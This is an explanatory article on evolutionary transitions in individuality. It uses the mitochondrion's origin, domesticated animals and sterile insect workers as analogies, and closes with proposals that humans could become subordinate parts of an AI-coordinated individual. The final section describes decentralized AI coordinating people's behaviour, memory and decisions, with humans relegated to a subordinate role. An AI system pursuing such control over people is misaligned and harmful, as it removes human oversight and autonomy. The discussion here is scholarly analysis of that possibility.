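# Mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile workers as analogies for humans under AI

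## What happens to the parts when organisms merge into larger ones

Evolutionary biologists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use mitochondria, domesticated animals and sterile insect workers as analogies to ask whether people could become subordinate parts of a larger system that AI directs. Mitochondria are the compartments that supply most of a complex cell's usable energy, and they descend from a bacterium that once lived on its own. Domesticated animals live and breed under human management. Sterile workers are the ants, bees and termites that feed and defend a colony while one or a few of its members breed.

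Some people who draw these comparisons expect a tolerable merger, and others use the same cases to warn of domination. Both groups rely on claims about what the bacterium, the cow or the worker ant lost and kept. These are biological claims, and biologists have a fairly well developed theory for two of the three cases.

### What counts as a transition

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit, called a higher-level individual, that reproduces and undergoes natural selection as a whole. Organelles such as mitochondria are parts of complex cells, body cells are parts of animals, and worker ants are parts of colonies.

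The theory took its present shape in 1995, when the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a book and a short paper. In the paper, *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) saw no theoretical reason for lineages to grow more complex over time, yet some have. They attributed the increase to a series of transitions. In many of these, units that had been able to replicate independently could afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. Genes joined into chromosomes. A bacterium and an archaeon (another kind of simple, single-celled microbe) joined to form the complex, or eukaryotic, cell. Cells joined into bodies, and insects into colonies.

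Their original list of eight also included another kind of event, changes in how living things store and pass on information. The last entry was the passage from primate societies to human societies through language. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts the criticism that no free-living units became parts of a higher-level individual when people began to talk. La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, make the same point about the genetic code, which greatly changed how information was transmitted but did not create a new unit for selection to act on. For mitochondria and workers, the relevant idea is the narrower one of a transition in individuality.

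How does one tell a completed transition from ordinary close cooperation? West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, require two things. One is mutual dependence: the units can replicate only as part of the larger whole. The other is a near absence of conflict inside the group, so that a biologist can treat the whole as a single individual maximizing its own fitness, which here means its success in leaving descendants. Applied to particular cases, the test gives results like these:

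| Case | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| Leaf-cutter ants and the fungi they grow | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Legumes and their root bacteria | No | No |
| Humans | No | No |

The middle rows show that dependence and harmony don't always occur together. *Melipona* bees need their colonies, but the colonies have too much internal conflict to count as single organisms. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeding females can manage without soldiers.

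Human societies fail on both counts, though not everyone agrees. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, keeps societies with natural language on his revised list because people in them cooperate on a large scale with non-kin and negotiate their division of labour. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, introduce a journal issue on whether human society is, or may become, a level of organisation that dominates the individuals within it. They call the field largely speculative, and the issue ends with Daniel McShea's four reasons to think that no such transition has happened or will happen soon. If West and colleagues are right, people would enter any merger with AI as complete individuals, and the merger would be a new event rather than the last stage of one already under way.

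### Selection at several levels

Natural selection requires three conditions. The members of a population must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must affect how many offspring each member leaves (differences in reproduction). Anything that meets these conditions can evolve by natural selection, whether or not it has genes or a body, and one thing that meets them can be inside another.

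Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, illustrates this with a beehive, which he compares to a set of Russian dolls. Colonies differ, for example in how well they defend their stores. They produce new colonies, and each new colony resembles its parent because all its members derive from the germ line of a single queen. Colonies that produce more new colonies leave more of their kind. The hive as a whole therefore meets all three conditions. The same is true, to some degree, of the bees, their cells, the mitochondria inside the cells (which still carry remnants of bacterial DNA), the chromosomes and the genes.

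A worker bee meets the conditions for natural selection only in part. She differs from her sisters and inherits her traits, but she leaves few or no offspring, so she nearly fails the condition of differences in reproduction. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) separates a living thing's physiology, which keeps it going, from its capacity to found a lineage and evolve. A bacterium has both. In a honeybee colony, the workers supply the physiology, and the queen and drones supply the lineage. The paper puts the worker in the same category as the mule, which eats, moves and works normally but leaves no descendants.

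Selection at one level can also work against selection at another. A cell in a bee or a human body normally stops dividing when the body's developmental programme requires it. If a mutation removes that restraint, the cell leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so selection among cells favours it even though the resulting cancer harms the body. Szathmáry writes that for a transition to succeed, the higher level must somehow constrain evolution at the lower one.

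The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls the result of that constraint de-Darwinization. Parts lose their capacity to vary, compete and reproduce independently, so natural selection among them weakens or nearly stops. The loss is a matter of degree. Human skin cells still divide and mutate, but their lineages end with the body. Whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mostly on whether it lies in the germ line (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm), and hardly at all on its own traits. Biologists sometimes say the parts have "exported" their fitness to the whole.

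De-Darwinization can reverse, though very rarely. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* (Stencel, 2026) gives the example of a facial tumour that spreads among Tasmanian devils when they bite one another. Its cells descend from the body cells of a devil, but they now multiply at their hosts' expense. They have become something close to a parasite, and they still cannot live without a host.

### Relatives and strangers

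The biologist David Queller distinguished two types of transition. A fraternal transition joins relatives, as in animal bodies and insect colonies. An egalitarian transition joins unrelated partners, as in the origin of the eukaryotic cell. "Egalitarian" does not imply equal power, since in the eukaryotic cell one partner ended up living inside the other.

What holds relatives together is shared genes. The standard statement is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, which predicts that selection will favour a costly act of help when

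rB − C > 0

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the one helped (both in units of fitness) and r is the genetic relatedness between them. For full siblings in a species like ours r is one half, so help spreads if it brings the sibling more than twice what it costs the helper. For cells that descend from one fertilized egg r is close to 1, and almost any net gain will do. This is how a body cell or a worker ant can give up reproduction altogether without selection eliminating the tendency: copies of its genes travel through the relatives it helps. Queller (2000), in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, finds high relatedness behind both the multicellular animals and the insect colonies.

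How a group forms affects whether it becomes permanently multicellular. According to West and colleagues, multicellular life that cannot return to single cells has evolved only where daughter cells stay attached after division, which makes the group a clone. Slime moulds instead form multicellular bodies by gathering separate cells. Those cells can be very closely related, but slime moulds have never evolved beyond a temporary multicellular stage.

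Unrelated organisms need some other reason to cooperate, because a bacterium gains nothing through the genes of an unrelated host. West and colleagues describe two ways in which helping can benefit the helper. If a symbiont (an organism that lives in close association with another) passes only from host parent to host offspring, then every extra offspring of the host can carry the symbiont's descendants, and the two lineages prosper or fail together. Alternatively, the host can reward and punish. Legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more, and squid that use luminous bacteria as camouflage eliminate those that do not glow. Both arrangements produce cooperation, but under the legume's arrangement the weaker partner is treated well only as long as it cooperates.

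Specialization also happens at a different stage. Cells of one clone start out alike and divide up the work only after they have formed a group, whereas partners from different species can already be specialized when they unite. Humans and AI systems are unlike each other, so a union between them would be an egalitarian transition, if it ever qualified as a transition.

### Control without merger

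Outside evolutionary biology, some theorists start from control instead of reproduction. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin used the term metasystem transition for the appearance of a new level of control over previously separate systems. The new level need not reproduce, and the systems under it may still be able to reproduce by themselves, so the term covers many more events than Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's does. Several writers who see a benign future for humans inside a larger whole argue from this tradition.

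Domestication is a lasting relation in which one species manages another's breeding and living conditions, though definitions differ on how much control it takes. A farm is arguably a new level of control over cattle, but it is not a higher-level individual, because the farmer and the herd reproduce separately. Unlike mitochondria and sterile workers, domesticated animals do not come from a recognised transition. They remain separate organisms managed by another species, and West and colleagues have no entry for them.

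The line between farming and merger is not entirely sharp, because farming can end in merger. Leaf-cutter ants grow fungi as a crop in their nests, and West and colleagues count that partnership as a completed transition. Wilmsen and Kost mention that the fungus cannot leave because it needs the ants to disperse it.

### Why these three, and what to ask of them

The three comparisons have different origins. Rainey proposes that people and the AI devices they carry could come to replicate together, which would make the origin of the eukaryotic cell the nearest precedent; he thinks a human version of the beehive is highly improbable. Long before AI, the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler applied the comparison with livestock to humans and machines. The comparison with insect colonies draws on the likening of human society to an organism, which Carmel and colleagues trace back to Herbert Spencer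 in the nineteenth century. That idea later fell into disrepute but has revived over the past two decades because human societies, like colonies, have an intricate division of labour and dense communication networks. AI adds the possibility that something non-human could direct the whole society.

In each case, something larger or more powerful ends up largely setting the terms on which another party lives, which makes these analogies attractive to people thinking about AI. The cases otherwise differ so much that general terms such as "absorbed" or "domesticated" are not very informative. Five questions distinguish them better.

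1. Who controls reproduction? For a part in a higher-level individual the answer is never simply the part itself. Control can lie with a breeder who chooses which animals mate, with a queen or fellow workers who suppress a worker's eggs, or with a host cell.

2. Can the party leave? Stencel distinguishes common interest by necessity from common interest by contingency. In both, the fitness of the parties rises and falls together. But a nerve cell cannot quit one cat and join another, whereas the gut bacterium *Bacteroides fragilis* can survive for two or three days in air and settle in a new host. Shared interest therefore does not show that anyone is free to go. The answer may also change with time: *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and supplies nutrients missing from their diet, now passes from one aphid generation to the next, and neither partner can replace the other.

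3. Which abilities does it lose? Specialization pays, West and colleagues explain, when a task yields disproportionately more as more effort goes into it, and the specialist then stops doing other things. Wilmsen and Kost add that units in an obligate partnership typically lose the ability to exist without the others. The loss often comes after the union, so a partnership that was easy to leave at the start may not stay so.

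4. Does the other side need it? Dependence can run in one direction only. Aphids cannot survive without *Buchnera*, but legumes can grow without their root bacteria. A partner whose disappearance would be fatal to the other side has a protection that a replaceable partner lacks, whatever the two may have contributed in the past.

5. Can it be harmed? Fitness is a count of descendants, and welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A lineage may multiply enormously while its members live badly. A sterile worker has next to no offspring, and that fact alone does not tell anyone whether her life is a bad one, or whether it is the kind of life that can go well or badly at all. Very few people think that a mitochondrion has a welfare to lose. Cattle are another matter, and about humans there is no doubt.

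## How a free-living bacterium became the mitochondrion

The mitochondrion descends from an alphaproteobacterium, one of a large group of bacteria that includes the root bacteria of many legumes and the cause of epidemic typhus. Roughly two billion years ago, one such bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, and all known complex cells descend from that pairing. Biologists have no fossil of the event and no living cell at an intermediate stage, so they reconstruct the steps from the genes of present-day organisms. They know the later steps fairly well but still argue about the early ones.

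### From partnership to dependence

Martin, Garg and Zimorski (2015), in *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*, count more than 20 published accounts of how complex cells and their mitochondria arose. They favour the hydrogen hypothesis, which Martin helped to devise. In this account, the host was an archaeon that needed hydrogen to live, as many methane-producing microbes do now. The bacterium respired when oxygen was present and otherwise fermented its food, which released hydrogen. An archaeon that stayed close to such a bacterium had a steady supply of hydrogen, and the contact grew tighter until the bacterium ended up inside. The host did not have to be a predator, since some bacteria live stably inside other bacteria that cannot swallow anything.

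Once inside, the bacterium still needed organic compounds such as sugars. The archaeon built its own substance out of gases and could not take in such compounds, so the bacterium would eventually have consumed its host from within. According to the hypothesis, DNA from the bacterium prevented this. Now and then a bacterial cell inside the host burst, and pieces of its DNA ended up in the host's chromosomes. They included genes for importing organic compounds and, in time, genes for all of glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down sugar and yields some usable energy. The host could now live on organic matter and pass some of it to the bacterium. It no longer needed to build its substance from gases, and it lost the ability to do so.

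All this could happen before the cell had any machinery for sending proteins back into the bacterium. The hypothesis also explains why the ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) in the main body of a complex cell are archaeal, while the cell's enzymes for glycolysis are, with one exception, bacterial.

In other accounts, the relationship began less amicably. *Phylogenomic Reconstruction Indicates Mitochondrial Ancestor Was an Energy Parasite* argues that the bacterium drained its host's energy before it supplied any. Another group of theories starts from the bacterium's ability to use up oxygen. All of these theories would lead to the same end state, so the mitochondrion's usefulness today does not show that the relationship began as a fair exchange.

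Researchers also disagree about how complex the host was before the merger. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, dated duplications in 135 gene families with a molecular clock, which converts differences between gene sequences into time and is calibrated with fossils. Duplications in genes from the alphaproteobacterial partner began about 2.2 billion years ago, and 85 per cent of the duplications in archaeal genes came earlier. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus before the merger, and they reject accounts that put the mitochondrion first, including the hydrogen hypothesis. Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, also infer from branch lengths in gene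 trees that the mitochondrion arrived late.

*Eukaryogenesis* (2026) replies that Kay and colleagues may well be right but infer a great deal from a single type of analysis. That caution seems fair, because both studies that favour a late mitochondrion estimate timing from rates of sequence change, and those rates may have been unusual in this period. The order of events affects when the host became dependent on the bacterium. In the hydrogen hypothesis, the host needs the bacterium from the start. If the host was already a complex cell that fed on other cells, it could probably have survived without the bacterium at first and become dependent later.

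### How a gene moves

Getting DNA from the organelle into the nucleus is the easy part. It still happens, and some mitochondrial fragments have become permanent features of human chromosomes. Most such fragments do nothing. For one of them to replace the original gene, several further things have to go right, which Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, set out in detail:

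1. DNA escapes from a damaged or dying organelle and lands in a chromosome, at a spot where it disrupts nothing essential.
2. The copy picks up the control sequences that switch a gene on in the nucleus.
3. It usually also picks up the code for a targeting signal, a short tag at the front of the protein that directs it to the mitochondrion.
4. Ribosomes in the main body of the cell make the protein, which threads through one channel in the organelle's outer membrane and another in the inner membrane. An enzyme then cuts off the tag.
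5. The protein folds and fits into place among its partners.
6. The cell now has two working copies, so a mutation that destroys one of them does little harm. If the nuclear copy fails, the cell is back where it started. If the organelle's copy fails and that loss spreads through the population, the move is complete.

None of this could work for proteins needed inside the organelle until the import channels existed. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* suggests that the import machinery arose only once, because all complex cells share it to some degree. Kay and colleagues date duplications in two of its gene families to between about 2.24 and 1.99 billion years ago, so import probably began soon after the merger. From then on, the organelle could lose a bacterial gene and still have the protein.

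### Why the process runs mostly one way

Working genes have moved from the nucleus into mitochondria in only a handful of known cases, for example in corals and plants. One reason is that a cell has many mitochondria but usually only one nucleus. If a mitochondrion bursts, the cell survives and the released DNA can reach the chromosomes, whereas a cell whose nucleus bursts leaves no descendants. Another reason is that once mitochondria have lost their own copy of a gene, a copy returning from the nucleus would have to reacquire whatever it needs to work there. Biologists call this asymmetry the gene-transfer ratchet, because a gene has repeated chances to move to the nucleus but almost never returns once it has moved.

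Resource savings also favor moving genes to the nucleus, because a cell carries many copies of the mitochondrial genome and would otherwise have to maintain each gene in every organelle. Butenko and colleagues report that, for most genes, these savings exceed the resources needed to make the protein outside the mitochondrion and import it.

A different ratchet, named after the geneticist Hermann Muller, affects the quality of the genes left behind. In a population that reproduces without sex, every lineage passes on all its harmful mutations and occasionally adds a new one. Recombination, the exchange of DNA between lineages, could assemble a clean genome out of two damaged ones. Without recombination, a population that loses its last undamaged genome by chance cannot get it back, short of a mutation that happens to reverse an earlier one. The least damaged genomes then carry one mutation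 each, and chance can eliminate them in turn. In the simplest model the expected number of undamaged genomes is

n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

where N is the size of the population, U is the average number of new harmful mutations per genome in each generation, and s is the fraction by which each mutation lowers reproduction. Suppose U is 0.1 and s is 0.01. A population of ten million then has about 450 undamaged genomes, and chance will seldom remove them all. A population of ten thousand has on average fewer than one, so the ratchet turns quickly. Bacteria that live only inside host cells, and pass to the next generation a few at a time, resemble the smaller population. Nuclear genes recombine whenever the host reproduces sexually.

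Butenko and colleagues propose that most gene transfers from the mitochondrion to the nucleus were slightly harmful at first. In their account, transfers became established when a population was small and its mitochondrial mutation rate was temporarily high, so that selection was too weak to prevent them. Until recently, they believed that genes moved to the nucleus for protection from mutation. They now object that a lower mutation rate benefits a lineage over many generations but gives no immediate advantage to the first cell with a nuclear copy. Outside the animals, mitochondrial DNA also does not usually mutate much faster than nuclear DNA. Their proposal fits the record, in which genes leave in bursts and most major lineages then keep nearly the same set for a billion years. Transfers have mostly stopped, and genes almost never move back to the mitochondrion.

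### How much is left

Biologists estimate how many genes the ancestor had by looking at its living relatives, because they cannot count its genes directly. The freshwater bacterium *Caulobacter crescentus* lives independently, while the typhus bacterium *Rickettsia prowazekii* can multiply only inside host cells.

| Genome | Protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| *Caulobacter crescentus* | nearly 3,800 |
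| *Rickettsia prowazekii* | about 830 |
| Mitochondria of jakobids (single-celled organisms), the largest known set | 66 or 67 |
| Human mitochondria | 13 |
| Baker's yeast mitochondria | 8 |
| Mitochondria of some single-celled parasites and their relatives | 1 or 2 |

*The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* estimates that between 1,000 and 3,000 genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus, which is consistent with the first two rows. Human mitochondrial DNA is a circle of about 16,000 base pairs with 37 genes. According to *Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells*, 13 of them code for proteins, 22 for transfer RNAs (which carry amino acids to the ribosome) and 2 for RNA parts of the ribosome. The same review cites an inventory of 1,136 proteins in human mitochondria, and Chen and colleagues count 1,135. Thirteen out of 1,136 is 1.1 per cent, so nuclear genes supply about 99 per cent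 of the organelle's proteins, as is commonly stated.

Butenko and colleagues give a separate figure, that over 99 per cent of the ancestor's genes have left the organelle, including genes that vanished altogether. Neither figure means that the nucleus now holds 99 per cent of the bacterium's genes. *Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations* cites an early study of yeast in which only about 10 per cent of the nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins clearly came from the bacterial ancestor. In mice and humans, about 35 per cent of the proteins sent to the mitochondrion have good matches in *Rickettsia*. The others mostly come from genes of different origin that replaced or supplemented what the organelle had lost, and they now carry out many of the functions the bacterium first contributed.

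### Why any genes stayed

Mitochondria still have some genes, though they should eventually have none if moving genes to the nucleus saves resources and is practically irreversible. The biochemist John Allen has the best-known explanation. Respiration passes electrons along a chain of protein complexes in the inner membrane. When one complex is in short supply, electrons back up and leak to oxygen, producing reactive molecules that damage the cell. The remedy is to make more of the missing component quickly, in that particular organelle.

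*Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* illustrates the point with a plant cell that has about 100 plastids. Plastids are the organelles of photosynthesis, and like mitochondria they descend from a bacterium and run an electron chain. If the relevant genes were all in the nucleus, a plastid that ran short of a component could signal for more, but the nucleus could respond only by increasing production for all hundred. Allen hypothesizes that the genes that stayed in the organelles are those that need local control.

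Allen predicted from this, in *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes* (2003), that an organelle that gives up respiration can lose its genome. Martin and colleagues count four independent lineages in which this happened, and consider Allen's theory the only satisfactory one.

Butenko and colleagues are less convinced. They note that nobody has found a widely shared mechanism by which the state of the electron chain controls mitochondrial genes, and that many mitochondria keep genes for ribosomal proteins, which don't carry electrons. The hypothesis has also become so flexible that almost nothing except the discovery of a respiring cell without mitochondrial DNA would refute it.

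The main rival explanation for why some genes stayed in the mitochondrion is that many of their proteins are highly hydrophobic, meaning that they repel water and settle into membranes. When researchers made human cells produce such proteins from nuclear genes, most went to the wrong membrane system. The exception, Atp8, is the least hydrophobic. Attempts to move six other human mitochondrial genes into the nucleus have failed. In yeast, some transfers worked after researchers made the protein less hydrophobic, though all the resulting strains had defects. Hydrophobicity is among the best predictors of which genes stay, but it can't explain the retained genes whose proteins mix readily with water.

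The two explanations are compatible, and both allow that chance played a part. In both, the mitochondrion kept what the nucleus could not easily supply from a distance.

### Organelles that lost their genomes

Nearly all mitochondria that use oxygen have a genome, and the one reported exception is probably an artefact. The organelles that lost theirs are reduced descendants of mitochondria, found mostly in parasites and in organisms that live without oxygen. Hydrogenosomes make hydrogen and have generally lost the respiratory chain. Mitosomes are smaller still and neither respire nor produce hydrogen. As *MitoCOGs* states, mitosomes and most hydrogenosomes lack a genome. One exception is the hydrogen-producing organelle of *Nyctotherus ovalis*, a single-celled organism, which still has a genome and part of its electron chain.

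A mitochondrion can lose its entire genome and still persist as an organelle. The intestinal parasite *Giardia* has mitosomes, which are reduced mitochondria with no DNA. Chen and colleagues find 59 proteins in them, all from nuclear genes. Such organelles tend to retain the machinery for importing proteins and for assembling iron–sulfur clusters, small chemical units that many enzymes need. Among complex cells, Chen and colleagues count five groups that independently lost the organelle's DNA.

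### One-parent inheritance, and the conflict that remains

A cell holds many copies of mitochondrial DNA, and those copies can differ. A copy that replicates faster than the others becomes more common within the cell even if it is worse for respiration, for the same reason that cancer cells become more common within a body. If both parents passed mitochondria to every offspring, such a variant could enter new family lines in each generation and spread through a species while harming every organism that carried it.

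*Energy, ageing, fidelity and sex* notes that animals usually inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers. A harmful variant then stays in the line where it arose, and natural selection removes it when that line does badly. One-parent inheritance is thus an example of the constraint on lower-level evolution that Szathmáry thought every successful transition needs. But lineages that never mix can't recombine, so harmful mutations can build up in them, a process called Muller's ratchet.

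A defective mitochondrial genome can spread when both parents contribute mitochondria, as they do in baker's yeast, where two cells mate by fusing and their mitochondria mix. "Petite" mutants, named for their small colonies, have lost much or all of their mitochondrial DNA and cannot respire, so they live by fermenting sugar. When some of these mutants mate with a normal cell, a large share of the offspring are petite too, and in extreme cases nearly all are. The usual explanation is that the defective genome consists of a short piece repeated many times, with a starting point for copying in each repeat, so it is copied more than the intact genome. Petites with no mitochondrial DNA have no defective genome to pass on, and their matings with normal cells yield normal offspring.

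In plants, one-parent inheritance creates a conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes. Most flowering plants pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen does not reduce the mitochondrial genome's own transmission. If the plant puts the saved resources into more or better seeds, the mutation spreads. Nuclear genes are passed on through both seeds and pollen, so the loss of pollen seriously reduces their transmission. In many species, selection has favoured nuclear "restorer" genes that switch the mitochondrial effect off. The condition is called cytoplasmic male sterility and is known from more than a hundred species. Breeders use it to produce hybrid seed, because a plant without pollen cannot fertilize itself.

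Mitochondrial DNA still evolves in ways that harm the organism carrying it, even after about two billion years and with only a few dozen genes left, so its de-Darwinization is incomplete. West and colleagues rate conflict in the complex cell as negligible, which is reasonable in comparison with a bee colony or a human society.

### The nitroplast, a more recent case

Mitochondria originated only once and very long ago, so a younger case is valuable. All animals, plants and fungi depend on bacteria and archaea to turn nitrogen gas into usable compounds. The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* has a bacterium that does this, UCYN-A, living inside it. In 2024 Tyler Coale and colleagues reported that UCYN-A imports proteins made from the alga's nuclear genes and divides in step with the host cell. *Living together* (2026) explains that for these reasons biologists now recognise it as an organelle,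 the nitroplast. They had previously known of only three comparable events, which produced the mitochondrion, the plastid and the photosynthetic organelle of an amoeba called *Paulinella*.

UCYN-A and its host show partnership, dependence and protein import. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, the two lineages have evolved together for about 91 million years. UCYN-A supplies its host with nitrogen compounds and receives carbon compounds in return. It has lost the genes for fixing carbon and for oxygen-producing photosynthesis, but has kept the full set for fixing nitrogen. Its genome, at about 1.4 million base pairs, is still more than 80 times as long as human mitochondrial DNA. *Metagenomics reveals the genetic diversity between sublineages of UCYN-A* reports that some of the imported proteins perform steps in pathways that UCYN-A cannot carry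 out alone because it has lost the genes for those steps.

The alga can lose its nitroplast and survive if researchers supply it with nitrogen compounds in culture, but biologists have found no evidence that the nitroplast can live without the alga. If the mitochondrion passed through a similar stage, the bacterium lost its independence well before the host did.

### The five questions for the mitochondrion

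The cell controls how its mitochondria reproduce. Nuclear genes supply the enzymes that copy mitochondrial DNA and most of the proteins that divide the organelle, and the host's mode of sexual reproduction determines which mitochondria reach the next generation. The cell does not control competition among the mitochondrial genomes within it, as in petite yeast.

A mitochondrion cannot maintain itself for long outside a cell, because it has genes for only about 1 per cent of its proteins. Early in the twentieth century the French biologist Paul Portier proposed that mitochondria could be grown outside cells, but Martin and colleagues note that he was growing bacterial contaminants.

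The mitochondrion has lost nearly all the abilities of a free-living bacterium, though it has kept respiration in most lineages. Animal mitochondria have also become more useful to the body by taking on roles in processes such as programmed cell death and immune defence. Chen and colleagues trace these roles largely to later additions from the nucleus.

In almost every known case, the cell needs its mitochondria, and this need protects them better than anything they retain of their own. But the protection depends on the cell needing the work they do. Where life without oxygen made respiration unnecessary, mitochondria lost their respiratory genes and often their whole genome, and one single-celled species appears to have lost the organelle altogether.

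Becoming a mitochondrion almost certainly did not harm the ancestral bacterium, because neither it nor a mitochondrion has any welfare to lose. The bacterium was extraordinarily successful in terms of fitness, with descendants in nearly every complex cell on Earth, but its case provides no evidence about how such a change would affect a creature that can suffer.

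## The proposal that humans could become AI's mitochondria

Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, studies how groups of bacteria become organisms. He has published three papers that apply the theory behind this work to people and AI. The first, from 2023, described a way for a person and an AI device to undergo natural selection as a pair. In 2025 he and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, imagined AI as the coordinating centre of a new individual in which humans supply the bodies, the energy and the offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey compared humans directly with mitochondria and warned that humans could end up "relegated to an essential but subordinate role".

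Rainey's confidence has varied. In 2023 he called such transitions "imminently realizable", while the 2026 paper considers what would have to be true for them ever to happen. According to the Max Planck Society's press release *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper does not predict that they will. Carmel and colleagues rate scenarios of this kind as more speculative than the other subjects of their journal issue, because guesses about a higher level that does not exist or is only beginning to emerge are hard to check.

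### How outside conditions can make a group evolve

A human being meets the conditions for natural selection, but a human together with a phone does not, because phones have no offspring and the owner's children get different phones. Every transition faces some version of this problem. Biologists normally explain complicated abilities, such as a group's ability to reproduce as a whole, by natural selection, but selection among groups cannot start until groups reproduce.

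Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make a group reproduce and undergo selection as a unit before it can do so by itself. His example is a pond where oxygen is plentiful only at the surface, and bacteria can stay there by sticking to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When the mat becomes too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat settles in its place. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, sinking acts as death, and resettlement acts as birth. Each new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Within a mat, the fastest-growing cells do best, but over many rounds slower cells that make more glue can outcompete them, because their mats last longer and produce more founders.

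Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell carried out a laboratory version with two partners for the 2023 paper. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a fluorescent protein, red in one and green in the other. An equal mix looks yellow. They filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with equal mixes and let the cells grow for 48 hours. They chose 30 of the 60 communities and discarded the rest. From each chosen community they took two samples of about 100 cells and put each sample into a fresh well, which brought the number back to 60. They repeated this for 35 rounds, or 70 days.

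In one version they chose the 30 communities closest to an equal mix, and in the other they chose 30 at random. Green cells grow faster than red ones and took over every community when the choice was random, but the communities stayed yellow when they were chosen by colour.

Choosing samples by colour could work because the samples are small. A sample of 100 cells from an equal mix contains 50 red cells on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. More than a quarter of such samples will contain fewer than 45 red cells or more than 55. If green cells outgrew red ones by, for example, 20 per cent in each round, a sample that started with 55 red and 45 green cells would end at a ratio of 55 to 54, almost perfectly yellow, and the experimenters would keep it. Without their choice, the advantage would compound, and after 35 rounds green cells would outnumber red ones by about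 590 to 1 (1.2 to the power of 35).

So groups can respond to selection even if they cannot reproduce on their own and their members have no ties to one another, provided that something outside supplies the births and deaths. Selection among groups can also outweigh selection among the cells inside them. Both results are solid for bacteria, but the experiment did not show the two strains becoming dependent on each other. Rainey expects this to happen if selection continues. If only one in ten new communities closely resembled its parent, and a mutant red cell interacted with green cells in a way that raised the figure to one in two, communities with the mutant would soon replace the others. In a mathematical model by Doulcier and colleagues that supports his view, cells evolve interactions that correct the colour of their own community, and the correction persists after the outside selection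 ends. For two unlike partners, the step from imposed to self-sustaining heredity has been shown only in a model. Single-species groups of bacteria have gone further in the laboratory, where some evolved life cycles that alternate between cells that build the mat and cells that disperse.

The experiment cannot show that people and AI would follow the same course. Rogers and McConnell chose which trait to select for, prevented movement between wells and destroyed half the population every two days. No authority controls human families in this way. Both strains were also living populations that mutate and reproduce, which an AI device is not.

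### A device that children inherit

Rainey proposes that law could do for people what the reeds do for bacteria. If a state required every person to have an AI device, and required parents to have its contents copied to their children's devices, the three conditions for natural selection would hold for pairs of person and device. The pairs would differ because the algorithms adapt to their owners, and a child's pair would resemble the parent's. The devices would also affect how many children people have, since phones already play a part in health, travel and the choice of a partner. Rainey sees little difference in principle between this and the early stages of the complex cell.

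Rainey notes that part of the rule already exists, because parents hand down phones with their applications on them, and children with new phones often get their parents' subscriptions. At first, only the device would depend wholly on its partner. Rainey expects selection on the human-device pairs to make the human wholly dependent too.

He also considers whether AI is special, since people have long made and passed on tools, and a hammer too can affect its owner's survival. He answers that a hammer barely responds to its user, while an AI system learns from a person and acts on that person in real time, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. This distinction is reasonable, but it helps his argument only if what the system learns from one family stays with that family.

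His main worry in 2023 was that states or religious or political groups would interfere with the copying and install algorithms that bias behaviour toward their own goals, not that AI would take command. He doubted that anyone could keep the inherited information free of outside influence.

Rainey writes that selection under the device rule would bring about an "alignment" of the partners' reproductive fates, meaning that the two would multiply or die out together. AI researchers use the same word for making systems pursue what people intend and value, and the first kind of alignment does not bring about the second. Selection would favour whatever device contents led to more surviving children, so a device that made its owners anxious but also gave them larger families would spread.

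The rule also works only if children get AI mainly from their parents. A symbiont that can spread between unrelated hosts may do well whatever happens to any one host's family. AI products currently reach people through employers, schools, shops and friends. A model succeeds when more people use it, and whether those people have children makes hardly any difference to its makers.

### AI as the informational centre

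The 2025 article, an opinion piece in the journal *PNAS*, does not use the device rule. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces its opening, which describes an AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function" and embedded in institutions across the world. Competitive, economic or ecological pressures could favour such a system for its ability to persist and to coordinate people. Rainey and Hochberg compare humans and AI to the partners that formed the complex cell, which also began in a loose association. Humans and AI might likewise become one individual, in which a decentralized AI coordinates people's behaviour, memory and decisions while humans provide reproduction, energy and bodies.

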